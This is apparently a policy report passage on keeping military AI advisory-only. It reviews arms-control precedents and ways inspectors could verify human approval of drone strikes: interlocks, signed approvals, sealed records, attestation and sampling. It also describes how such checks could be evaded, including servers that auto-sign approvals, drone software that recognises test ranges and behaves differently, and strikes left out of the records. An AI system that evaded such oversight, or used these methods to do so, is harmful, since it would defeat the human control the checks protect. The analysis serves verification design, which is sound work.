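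The United States dropped the rule even faster. At a naval conference in 1921–22, its delegation had presented a report predicting that the public's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that tried to approve unlimited submarine warfare. On 7 December 1941, Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the US Asiatic Fleet, ordered unlimited submarine warfare two hours after the first Japanese strike on Pearl Harbor, according to a book review from the Naval Submarine League. The chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, issued a similar order about two and a half hours later.

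Stark had prepared for this. Wisecup's 2010 review, *Execute Against Japan*, describes how a March 1941 memorandum recommended unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan and the navy's General Board rejected it. Stark kept the memorandum. He knew the State Department would never consent, so he did not raise the matter before the war, but he told Hart what he intended. No surviving document shows that the president took part in the decision.

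In *Execute Against Japan*, Holwitt (2009) credits American submarines with 55% of the Japanese ships sunk in the war, although the submarine force had only about 1.6% of the navy's personnel. A rule against such an effective campaign was unlikely to survive unless breaking it had serious consequences for the violator, and Japan could do little to retaliate in kind.

The rule had restrained the US Navy in peacetime. Wisecup reports that American submarine commanders trained to attack fast, armoured warships, and that many thought an enemy could hunt them down as pirates if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning. They had developed very few of the tactics they would need. By the end of 1942 they had sunk 180 ships, about as many as German submarines sank in two months of that year. Faulty torpedoes were the main reason for the low total, but the training contributed. A state that takes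 an advisory-only limit seriously could likewise enter a war with crews who have never practised fighting without it.

Holwitt calls the American campaign a plain violation of international law. Mallison and Mallison disagree, arguing that merchant ships that sailed in convoys and reported submarines were in effect part of the enemy's navy. Article 22 could not settle the question because it did not define a merchant ship. An Italian delegate had asked for a definition at the 1921–22 conference, but the American Elihu Root replied that no term was better understood.

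The rule remained law despite both sides' conduct. The US Navy reissued its instructions in April 1944 with Article 22 still in them, more than two years after it had stopped obeying the article. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Proces-Verbale relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* still lists the 1936 agreement as in force.

This is the closest precedent for an advisory-only limit. Both let states own a useful weapon but require an extra step before they use it. An enemy can make that step hard to take, as Britain did by arming its merchant ships. A state today could do the same by jamming the links its rival's officers use to approve strikes. The rival could then say, with some justification, that its enemy had made the rule impossible to follow.

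### Poison gas: restraint under threat of retaliation

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession. Many states added that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first, so for them the protocol banned only first use.

The limit on using poison gas came under heavy pressure in the Second World War. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan. Yet none of the four used gas in battle on a significant scale.

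Scharre and Lamberth give two main reasons why armies held back from using gas. First, armies knew from the First World War that gas would not decide the outcome. It had killed about 90,000 people, or roughly 0.5% of the dead, and troops with masks could fight on. Second, each side expected the other to retaliate with gas, so using it first would have made the war worse for both without helping either to win.

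Restraint failed where the victims could not retaliate. Japan used gas in China, which had no gas of its own, and Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust. Roosevelt tried to extend the threat of retaliation to cover China in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, which promised Japan "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it continued.

The United States was not a party to the Geneva Protocol. Roosevelt nevertheless agreed with Churchill that the Allies would use gas only in retaliation, according to EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath*, a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied gas policy. This supports the view that the rule's legal status mattered less than what each side expected the other to do.

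Fear of retaliation only partly explains why Germany held back from chemical warfare in the Second World War. Legro (2000) points out that Germany entered the war unable to deliver many of its latest chemical agents. It then did well with conventional weapons and ran short of raw materials. Some of its apparent restraint was therefore a lack of means or need.

The rule's simplicity also helped. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

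The bombing of cities is a useful comparison with gas because the same governments tried to limit both in the same war. At first Britain and Germany tried to bomb only military targets in each other's territory, but those targets were in or near cities and the bombers were very inaccurate. On 24 August 1940, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and within weeks both sides had abandoned restraint. Gas was easier to control because leaders could keep it in central stores and anyone could tell when an army had used it.

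Like the ban on gas, an advisory-only limit is backed by the threat of retaliation, but a missing human approval is much harder to notice than a cloud of chlorine.

### Blinding lasers: an early ban on a weapon few armies needed

In the early 1990s, lasers were becoming good enough for armies to build weapons that would permanently blind soldiers. In 1995, states banned these weapons in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The protocol forbids lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind people using their unaided eyes.

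The ban on lasers that permanently blind people has faced little pressure. Many militaries could build such a laser, but none has fielded one. Scharre and Lamberth observe that blinding a soldier is not obviously worse than killing one, so horror alone can't explain this restraint. They attribute much of it to how little the ban takes away. Armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily and achieve much the same thing in battle. No army depended on the banned lasers either, so no units had to be disbanded and no officers' careers were at stake.

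An advisory-only limit would still leave militaries a substitute, terminal guidance towards a target that a person has chosen, much as the ban on blinding lasers left them dazzlers. There is no such substitute for hunting mobile launchers under wide-area jamming.

The drafters also based the ban on what a laser is designed to do rather than on its power or wavelength, because engineers would soon have changed those. Scharre and Lamberth think rules on new technology last longer when written this way. For AI, their view favours a rule about who decides to attack over one about model size or type of software. But the laser ban came before the weapon, while an advisory-only limit would come after warships with automatic guns and, if the evidence from Zaporizhzhia is right, the first drones that choose their own targets.

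### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention went further than the Geneva Protocol by forbidding states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It set up no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was building a new generation of biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme was huge and secret, and it continued into the 1990s. One warning sign came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no inspectors had the right to investigate. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

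The repeated game explains why so little deterred the Soviet leaders. If a violation stays hidden for 20 years, k is 240 months. Even for a patient government with δ at 0.99, δ^k is about 0.09, far below the 0.5 that compliance required in the original example. The United States had also renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it had none to retaliate with.

Scharre and Lamberth still count the convention among the most successful weapons bans, with exceptions. That is fair if success is measured by how many states comply or how rarely the weapons have been used. It is too generous for a limit between rivals, because the main violator, the Soviet Union, was one of the two powers whose restraint mattered most. The United States kept its promise for two decades without knowing that the Soviet Union was breaking its own. It could do so without serious harm because it had nuclear weapons and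 the Soviet programme never decided a war.

### Landmines: what happens when the threat returns

States first tried to regulate landmines without banning them. A 1980 protocol required armies to keep mines away from civilians, for example by fencing or marking minefields, and many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. A coalition of campaign groups then pushed for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which are designed for a person to set off, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997.

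By 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members, and they had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Their absence mattered little to most European members while they expected no invasion. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many states felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed this calculation. Human Rights Watch found that Russian forces had used at least seven types of anti-personnel mine within the first few months. States on Russia's border could now imagine their own troops holding a long front against an army that used mines freely. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, remained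 in the treaty.

Those five states followed the treaty's withdrawal rules: they announced their decision and waited the required six months. The treaty also delays a withdrawal if the state is at war when the six months end, so Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Instead, it declared in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

This case is relevant to an advisory-only limit in two ways. Russia, the most dangerous neighbour, was outside the treaty, so members that left did not release it from any obligation. The value of the weapon also changed, though the weapon itself stayed much the same. A government that now considers autonomous drones unnecessary may change its mind after watching a neighbour lose ground to them, so a limit meant to last indefinitely has to survive changes in threat as well as in technology. An exit clause requiring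 six months' notice would at least give rivals time to respond, which they would not have if a government broke the limit in secret.

### Scoring an advisory-only limit

In the table below, 2 means a condition favours an advisory-only limit on conventional weapons, 1 means its effect is mixed, and 0 means it works against the limit. The scores are judgments based on the cases above.

| Condition | Score | Reason |
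|---|---|---|
| Low military value of the forbidden act | 2 for strikes on fixed targets, 0 for hunting mobile targets under jamming | The first loses minutes and the second loses the targets |
| Clear line | 1 | "A person approves every attack" is simple, but time and information are matters of degree |
| Easy detection | 0 | A strike looks the same with or without approval |
| Few parties | 1 | Two great powers could begin, but many states can build the weapons |
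| Ability to retaliate in kind | 2 between equals, 0 against a much weaker state | A rival with similar drones can remove its own approvals quickly |

The score for clarity could reasonably be lower. An advisory-only limit would regulate how military AI is used without banning it, and Scharre and Lamberth's summary of past attempts lists three limits of that kind, covering submarines, landmines and incendiary weapons. The first two failed and the third had mixed success.

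Treaty wording can help a little. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions use the words "never under any circumstances" in the main text and put the exceptions in the definitions. A treaty on AI could forbid any attack without a person's approval and put the exception for a ship's last-second missile defence in its definitions. That would make the rule easier to remember and more embarrassing to break, but it would not help an officer who has 86 seconds per target.

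The number of parties to a weapons limit depends on what it covers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that agreements are harder to sustain when more actors can get the technology and when one defection gives others a reason to defect. Both conditions apply to drones that run on computers costing around $100. A limit between two powers might last for a while, but each would also be watching states outside the agreement.

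Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a good result on one condition may not make up for a bad one on another. The ban on biological weapons, for example, had a fairly clear line and wide support, but a state that could cheat undetected still did.

It is harder to judge how much horror autonomous weapons will provoke. Many people find the injuries from gas and blinding lasers repugnant, but a drone's warhead causes the same wounds whether a person or a machine chose the target. Revulsion would have to come from the idea of a machine deciding to kill, or from a disaster that people could clearly trace to one. States did not grasp the full horror of gas until armies had used it, so public opinion on autonomous weapons may still change a great deal.

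### Why surviving limits may mislead

Even an accurate reading of these cases could give too hopeful a picture, because states choose which limits to accept. They tend to accept limits that require them to give up little, and those are easier to keep.

Suppose states consider 100 weapons limits that require little sacrifice and 100 that require a lot. They adopt 50 of the undemanding limits, of which 45 hold, and 5 of the demanding ones, of which 1 holds. In total, 46 of the 55 adopted limits hold, or 84%. That figure would greatly overstate the next demanding limit's chance of holding, since only one in five of those held. Even one in five may be too high for a typical demanding limit, because states probably adopted those five under unusually good conditions.

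Scharre and Lamberth write that most successful bans cover weapons that are "not particularly effective". The clearest example is the ban on blinding lasers. It shows that states can keep a promise not to build something they hardly wanted, but it gives little evidence of whether they would give up drones that might win a battle.

The record also leaves out some successes, because states sometimes hold back without signing a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from building large numbers of neutron bombs, which kill people while leaving buildings mostly intact, and from an arms race in anti-satellite weapons. Historians know about these cases because the programmes were prominent. They may have missed others, though probably not enough to reverse the bias.

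### The reply from nuclear arms control

Nuclear treaties are the best answer to this objection, because few people think nuclear weapons are useless. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences from 1972 to 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it lasted until 2019. Other agreements froze and later cut the number of long-range weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most states have gone without nuclear weapons. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and nine states have nuclear weapons today instead of the 25 to 30 that many people once expected.

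The superpower treaties show that rivals can accept limits on weapons they value and keep to those limits for decades, even while threatening each other with destruction. This refutes the strong form of the objection, that only worthless weapons are ever limited. The treaties are less encouraging for a limit that keeps military AI advisory, because they had advantages that such a limit would lack.

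Earlier weapons limits capped forces without removing the ability to retaliate, so a country with thousands of warheads could discover a violation late and still be safe. Russia's tests of a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited came to light in 2012, and the United States did not leave the treaty until 2019. It could take seven years to respond because the extra missiles could not win a nuclear war. In contrast, a few days of undetected autonomous attacks might decide a war over an island.

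The treaties also governed what each side built and deployed in peacetime, when Scharre and Lamberth think complicated rules are easier to keep than in battle. No large war between the parties ever tested these rules, and an advisory-only limit matters most in combat.

Having only two parties also helped, and several treaties ended partly because of countries outside them. The United States left the missile-defence treaty over long-range missiles from North Korea and Iran, and both Washington and Moscow had complained that the INF Treaty did not bind China. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which limited US and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted far longer with many more members, but building a nuclear weapon is difficult, and inspectors can check for signs of it.

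Nuclear limits have also been verified far more than limits on other weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements over more than 50 years. It finds only two major agreements with such requirements for all other weapons since the Second World War, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe, and the second has collapsed. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and inspectors could examine the missiles. Approving a strike leaves nothing comparable to photograph or count, so states would need a different kind of evidence before they could rely on the nuclear precedent.

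## Inspecting weapons and command systems

Inspectors checking an advisory-only limit at an air base will learn little by looking at the drones, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can have the same airframe, camera, computer and warhead as one that attacks by itself. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that converting one into the other "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want to ban autonomous weapons. Like the Patriot, a loitering munition may switch between the two modes in service, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*.

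Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject any inspection of their control software as much too intrusive. Even if they allowed an inspection and it found nothing, once the inspectors left they could quickly upload software that lets the weapon attack by itself. Altmann concludes that inspectors can almost never confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously.

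Banning all armed drones would avoid both problems, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings. But Altmann counts about 40 countries that already own armed uncrewed aircraft and does not expect them to give these up soon. An advisory-only limit would let them keep the aircraft.

### Counting warheads through a canister wall

Cold War inspectors solved a similar problem. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on a mobile launcher, and American negotiators feared that the canister might hide an SS-20. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' website, describes the solution.

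Nuclear warheads give off neutrons that pass through the wall of a missile canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both one-warhead and three-warhead missiles at Soviet bases to set a benchmark. Later teams took measurements only from outside each canister. A missile counted as legal if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the reading.

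The method worked because the neutrons came from the warheads themselves, so the Soviet Union could not hide the extra ones by changing something else. The measurement also revealed little about the rest of the missile. And missiles are hard to move unnoticed. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

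Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, and that AI has no equivalent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the same point about data centres, where inspectors would find no physical trace that separates permitted from forbidden computation. A drone's computer likewise looks and weighs the same whichever program it runs.

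The closest substitute may be the faint radiation that a computer emits as it runs. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes attaching a monitor to the weapon to detect unexpected changes in this radiation. As with the missiles, inspectors would first need a benchmark from a drone they knew to be compliant. But every legitimate update could change the benchmark, and a drone that skipped a request for approval might emit nearly the same radiation as one that made it.

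Inspectors could also look for AI chips. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers the lack of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone has no autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because ordinary processors may be enough for small drones. Finding a chip proves little under an advisory-only limit, which allows onboard AI to steer a drone to a target a person has chosen.

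### Interlocks that wait for a human signal

An interlock physically blocks an action until some condition is met. For example, the interlock in a microwave oven keeps it from starting while the door is open. On an armed drone, an interlock could keep the missile-release circuit disconnected until the operator's console sends a signal.

Mittelsteadt's version limits what inspectors need to see. They may examine the code and wiring of the weapon-release system, which is called a "verification zone". Secret parts such as the operating system stay closed in "quarantine zones", which inspectors assume contain AI. A checkpoint between the zones lets through only certain instructions, so navigation software might send coordinates to the weapon but could not send "fire". Inspectors then trace every path to the release system, and the drone passes inspection if every command to fire has to come from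 the human console.

A sealed interlock on each drone would let inspectors confirm that, on the day of the visit, nothing on board could release the weapon by itself. It would also slow a breakout. A software update might reach 10,000 drones overnight, but if a mechanic needs 20 minutes to bypass each interlock, 100 mechanics would need about 33 hours. That would add only a little to the response window, but it would involve many more people than an update and leave broken seals for inspectors to find.

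However, the interlock detects only a signal, and a computer in the command post can send the same signal as an officer's button. Interlocks are also hard to fit to one-way attack drones, which strike by flying into their targets. The interlock would have to control the fuse, and once an operator had armed the warhead for one truck, the interlock could not detect whether the drone then picked another. Mittelsteadt concedes that the subsystems of many existing weapons may be too interconnected to separate in this way, so militaries would have to introduce the design gradually in new weapons.

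*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) reports faults found in experiments with one such device, a safety board that could veto commands to a group of flying and ground robots. In an early version, the board and the sensors used different clocks, so every reading looked out of date and the board froze the whole fleet. When the clock stuck at a plausible time, the board kept accepting readings from a sensor that had stopped updating. In another fault, the software treated each renewal of an authorisation as a new mission and selected the nearest drone again. An approval to attack would therefore have to be valid for one target and expire after one use.

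### Signed approvals

A digital signature can tie an approval to a particular strike. The approving officer's device would use a secret key to sign a message specifying the target, the weapon, the time and a single-use number. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The weapon would not fire without a valid signature, and inspectors could later compare the list of signatures with the list of strikes.

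A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the key approved that strike. *A-Tag* (2026) points out that ordinary systems accept any authorised action, whether a person or a program started it. A state could therefore leave its officers' keys on a server that immediately signs every recommendation. *A-Tag* proposes a device that signs a file only after checking that a live human is present. The check does not establish who the person is or whether they have authority, so a military would have to combine it with a personal key.

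Inspectors would also have to trust a signing device that belongs to the state under inspection. That state could build a version that skips the check for a live human, or order a conscript to approve every request. Examining devices taken at random from working command posts would help inspectors detect altered devices, but not a conscript who approves everything.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems, including autonomous weapons, to identified legal persons and having software check the systems' legal authority as they act. This would help establish who is answerable for a strike. But registration would not show that a human approved the strike, because the scheme covers agents that act without human approval of each action.

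### Sealed records of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking what happened in each attack, rather than trying to prove what a weapon could do. The operator's console would record the video and data the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander. The operator and commander would each keep a physical key, and the weapon would not work without the keys.

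The state would keep this record, and a "glass box", a device whose hardware and software everyone would know, would compute a hash of it. A hash is a short code that is easy to calculate from a file but infeasible to turn back into the file. In Mittelsteadt's example, the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis become a string of 64 characters. If anyone later changed a single bit of the record, its hash would no longer match the one the glass box computed.

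The glass box stores the hash with the time of the attack command. A second glass box on the weapon records when the weapon fires and receives a copy of the hash by radio. An international organisation collects the hashes on regular visits. If it has doubts about a strike, it asks the state for the original record, recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. The recorded time of the command must be earlier than the time of the shot, and the copy on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with that console.

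A one-way drone destroys its glass box when it attacks, so Altmann's 2024 version of the scheme has the drone send its data to the control station beforehand. If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has locked on, the record can still cover the choice of target, but not the last seconds of flight.

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it. But the record could have been false from the start, for instance if the state fed the console a staged video of an operator. The state could also launch drones without a glass box. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person, and they claim only that the evidence would be hard to forge. In 2024 Altmann still called for systematic study of how states might cheat.

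Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since militaries already record their remote-controlled attacks. This is right for data storage. If each of a million attacks a year produced 30 seconds of video from two cameras at 2 megabits per second, the recordings would take up 15 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. The estimate is less convincing for hardware, because someone would have to install and inspect glass boxes on a million cheap drones.

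The proposal exempts last-second missile defences from the ban but not from record-keeping, so inspectors could check that a ship's automatic gun had fired only at incoming weapons. It is much stricter than an advisory-only limit in one respect, because commanders would need enough information to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment", which would rule out much of the decision support that an advisory-only limit allows.

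### Proof that the approved software is running

Remote attestation lets a computer report which software it has loaded. Typically, a protected chip computes a hash of the software at startup and signs it together with a new number from the inspector, so that the computer can't reuse an old answer. The inspector compares the hash with that of the approved version. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) includes attestation among the defences for small drones. It also lists ways to defeat attestation, such as bypassing the startup checks, replaying valid reports and compromising the system that verifies them.

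A report that a device is safe can also go out of date immediately. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) describes a device that is compromised only after the verifier has declared it safe. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting weapons with a device that regularly hashes the code and broadcasts the result. This would shorten the time between checks, but a drone that keeps transmitting in wartime is easier for the enemy to find. Software-only checks may also be inadequate, since *ESAU* (2026) notes that they depend on strict timing and strong assumptions.

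A more basic weakness is that a hash identifies a program without showing what it does. If the approved program has an automatic mode, as the Patriot's does, the hash will be the same whether or not that mode is on, unless it also covers the settings. Someone would also have to examine the program before approving it, and Altmann expects militaries to refuse such intrusive inspection. Attestation usually protects a device's owner from hackers, but here the owner is the one being checked and may have laboratories that can open the chip and copy its key.

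*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure hardware designed for data-centre chips might be adapted to drones. A state could stop the verification at any moment, but the arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. If the verification reports stopped, the rival would at least have a warning. But reports also stop when drones crash or lose their signal to jamming, so this warning would be least reliable in a war.

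### Challenge inspections

Inspections at short notice can reveal what a state has not had time to hide. The usual model is the Chemical Weapons Convention. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains, inspectors routinely visit declared sites, and any member that suspects cheating can request a surprise inspection. No member made such a request in the convention's first 25 years, probably in part because doing so amounts to a public accusation.

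The INF Treaty's short-notice rules required the host to bring a team of up to ten inspectors to the site within nine hours. That was fast enough for missiles, but in nine hours a drone unit could restore the approved software on every aircraft. Sealed records help because the unit can't rewrite hashes that the international organisation already holds.

The inspectors would do better to look for things that take longer to change, such as bypassed interlocks, missing glass boxes and unregistered weapons. They could also count the consoles. If a unit with five consoles had carried out 2,000 attacks in an hour, its operators would have had an average of nine seconds of console time per attack.

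In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining the records with routine inspections of the places where states develop, make, store and use these weapons. Such inspections are realistic mainly in peacetime, since few governments would admit foreign inspectors to a working air base during a war. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends that states start with an incomplete verification system for AI, with powers that let them close its gaps quickly once the political will exists.

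### Trials with the link cut

Inspectors could also test what a weapon does when nobody can give it orders. They would choose a drone at random, fly it over a range with dummy vehicles, cut its communications link before an operator had picked a target, and see whether it attacked. In another trial, they would cut the link after the operator had picked a vehicle, then hide that vehicle and leave a similar one in view. A compliant drone would abort the attack instead of attacking the other vehicle.

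An attack in either trial would be strong evidence that the drone can violate the limit.

A drone that holds back during the trial is much weaker evidence, because the unit may have switched off its autonomous mode for the day. The drone's software could also recognise a test range from its coordinates and behave differently there. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly when they detected an emissions test, which American regulators exposed in 2015. Inspectors could reduce the problem by hashing the drone's software and settings just before the trial and comparing the hashes with those from drones in ordinary units. The host would probably object that the trial shows a rival how its drones behave under jamming.

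### How many records to check

Inspectors who rely on sealed records don't have to read them all. Suppose 5% of engagements bypassed a human. Each randomly chosen record then has a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that 59 records are all clean is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. Checking 59 records therefore gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If p is the share of engagements that bypassed a human, the number of records needed for a 95% chance is

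n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share that bypassed a human | Records to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of engagements, so 59 records are enough for a war with 2,000 strikes or 200,000. But the calculation is valid only if the records are complete, the sample is chosen at random and the approvals are authentic.

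Suppose a state carries out 1,000 strikes, 50 of them without approval, and leaves 40 of those 50 out of the records. Only 10 of the remaining 960 records show a violation, and the chance of finding one in a sample of 59 falls to about 47%. If the state leaves out all 50, the chance falls to zero. Inspectors can check whether the records are complete by counting weapons. If a unit received 10,000 registered drones and has 7,000 left, it should have records or accident reports for the other 3,000.

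Inspectors should choose records at random, so that the state cannot predict or influence the selection. They should choose only after the international organisation has the hashes, perhaps using a random number to which both sides have contributed. Otherwise the state could prepare convincing files for the strikes it expects them to examine.

If a program signs approvals with officers' keys, every record will look clean and a larger sample will not help. It is easier to correct for inspectors missing only some violations. If they recognise half of the violations they see, the share of records with a violation they can detect falls from 5% to 2.5%, and they need 119 records instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding one.

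Inspectors can also sample most heavily where cheating is most tempting. If 500 of 10,000 strikes were against mobile launchers under jamming, and all 100 violations were among those 500, a sample from all the strikes would need 299 records, because only 1% of them were violations. A sample from the 500 would need 14. Altmann would also let the organisation request particular records when it has doubts about a strike.

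### Keeping military secrets

Full engagement records would expose the kinds of military secrets that make states reluctant to accept inspections. An article in War on the Rocks argues that although better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations, it makes this problem worse by letting them infer more secrets from what they see.

The simplest way to protect military secrets is to delay disclosure. Altmann proposes that states hand over records once they no longer affect the fighting, after some months but probably not much more than a year. In the repeated game with its original numbers, a rival had to detect cheating and respond within 13 months, so a one-year delay would leave one month to check the records and act. Records disclosed a year after a three-day breakout can support punishment but come too late to prevent defeat. Some secrets, such as a camera's resolution, also need protection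 for much longer than a year.

Until disclosure, the state hands over only the hashes. Gubrud and Altmann write that a stolen database of hashes would reveal no useful intelligence. That is slightly too optimistic, because each hash has a time stamp, so a rival could count the attacks and see when they peaked. Handing over the hashes in monthly batches would make this information less useful, but it would also give the state more time to leave some out.

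A zero-knowledge proof could protect the contents permanently. It shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A state might prove that every record in a batch contains an authorised officer's signature, made before the shot and for the right target, without identifying the officer or the target.

Much current research attempts the harder task of proving that a particular AI model produced a particular output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, proving a single pass takes close to 15 minutes. *zkComposer* (2026) measured 147.7 seconds to produce a proof for 64 tokens (short pieces of text), about 1,560 times as long as the model took to produce the response. Image recognition is closer to what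 a drone does, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a system that takes 2.2 seconds per image to produce proofs for VGG-16, an older model. At that rate, proving the model's output for 300 video frames would take 11 minutes.

That is fast enough for records that states disclose months later. But proof that the approved model recognised a truck does not show that a person approved the attack. The proof about signatures would be more useful and should need far less computing power, because checking a signature is much simpler than running a neural network. It would not cover strikes that the state left out.

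Secure hardware is a faster alternative, but Xia and colleagues note that its users have to trust the manufacturer. China is unlikely to accept an American chip as proof of American compliance, and the United States would probably not accept a Chinese chip as proof of China's.

The ratings for signed logs, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs in the table below come from *Beyond Training* (2026) and apply to commercial AI services. "Deployable" means that companies already sell the underlying technology, which is a much lower standard than the one needed to convince a rival army. The other two rows are judgments based on the proposals above.

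| Technique | Maturity in 2026 | What an agreement on weapons would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed disclosure | Ready | An agreed delay and list of contents |
| Sealed records | Hashing is routine, but glass boxes are still a proposal | Tested devices, including a version for one-way drones |
| Signed activity logs | Deployable | Keys that only a live, authorised person can use |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Two to three years away | Chips that both rivals trust |
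| Zero-knowledge proofs of AI outputs | Five to ten years away | Faster proofs for the models in weapons |

Drones may also need their own research programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, covers only large-scale AI development and deployment, and notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

An indefinite limit would also have to remain verifiable after its original cryptography became insecure. Mittelsteadt notes that researchers have found serious flaws even in hash functions that the US standards agency supported. The parties would need a procedure for replacing old methods and resealing old records before anyone learned to forge those records.

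### Pressing a button and making a decision

Even if inspectors could prove that a live, authorised officer pressed a button before every strike, they would not know whether the officer had decided anything. Gubrud and Altmann raised this problem in 2013, asking whether an operator with only one possible target in view could simply say "go", and whether a conscious thought read by a brain-computer interface would count. They suggest that a treaty might ban such interfaces and require one unmistakable action to select a target when there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. These rules would prevent some accidents, but an officer could perform both actions in two seconds without looking at the evidence.

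Signed approvals can sometimes show that an officer did not have time to decide. If one officer's key signed 180 approvals in an hour, the officer had an average of 20 seconds for each. Inspectors would need only the number and times of the signatures, so the state would not have to reveal any targets. A treaty could set a maximum, such as 30 approvals per officer per hour, which would allow an average of two minutes for each. A state might evade this by spreading approvals across the keys of off-duty officers, so inspectors would have to check the keys against the duty roster.

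An operator may take a long time to approve a target without making a real decision. A better test would be to plant false targets and see whether operators reject them, but no military would let its enemy do this in its command system. A state could run the tests itself, seal the results as it does its engagement records, and later disclose a random sample. Its rival would still have to judge whether the false targets had been hard enough to spot.

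## Detecting violations without access to the weapon

Most of the checks in the previous section need the suspected state to cooperate. If it turns inspectors away, or sends them home when a war begins, its rivals can judge its compliance only from what they observe, intercept or capture.

### Signs in how weapons behave

Outsiders can rarely tell from the speed of an attack whether a person approved it, because they rarely know when the attacker first saw the target. Suppose a truck leaves a tunnel and a drone dives at it one second later. ARI's estimate of how fast people can think implies that nobody judged the truck in that second. But another sensor may have spotted the truck before it entered the tunnel, and an officer may have approved the attack then. A cheating state could also program its drones to wait ten seconds before diving, which would make them only slightly less effective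 against most ground targets.

Attacks that continue under complete jamming are better evidence. But the attacker can reply that a pilot locked on before the link failed, that an officer approved fixed coordinates before launch, or that the drone trailed a fibre-optic cable. Timing can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose jamming covers a radius of 20 km and the drone flies at 25 metres per second. It reaches the centre after more than 13 minutes without a radio link. If it then hits a moving launcher that drove out of a shed five minutes earlier, no pilot can have locked on to that launcher by radio. The defenders can also search the ground for a cable.

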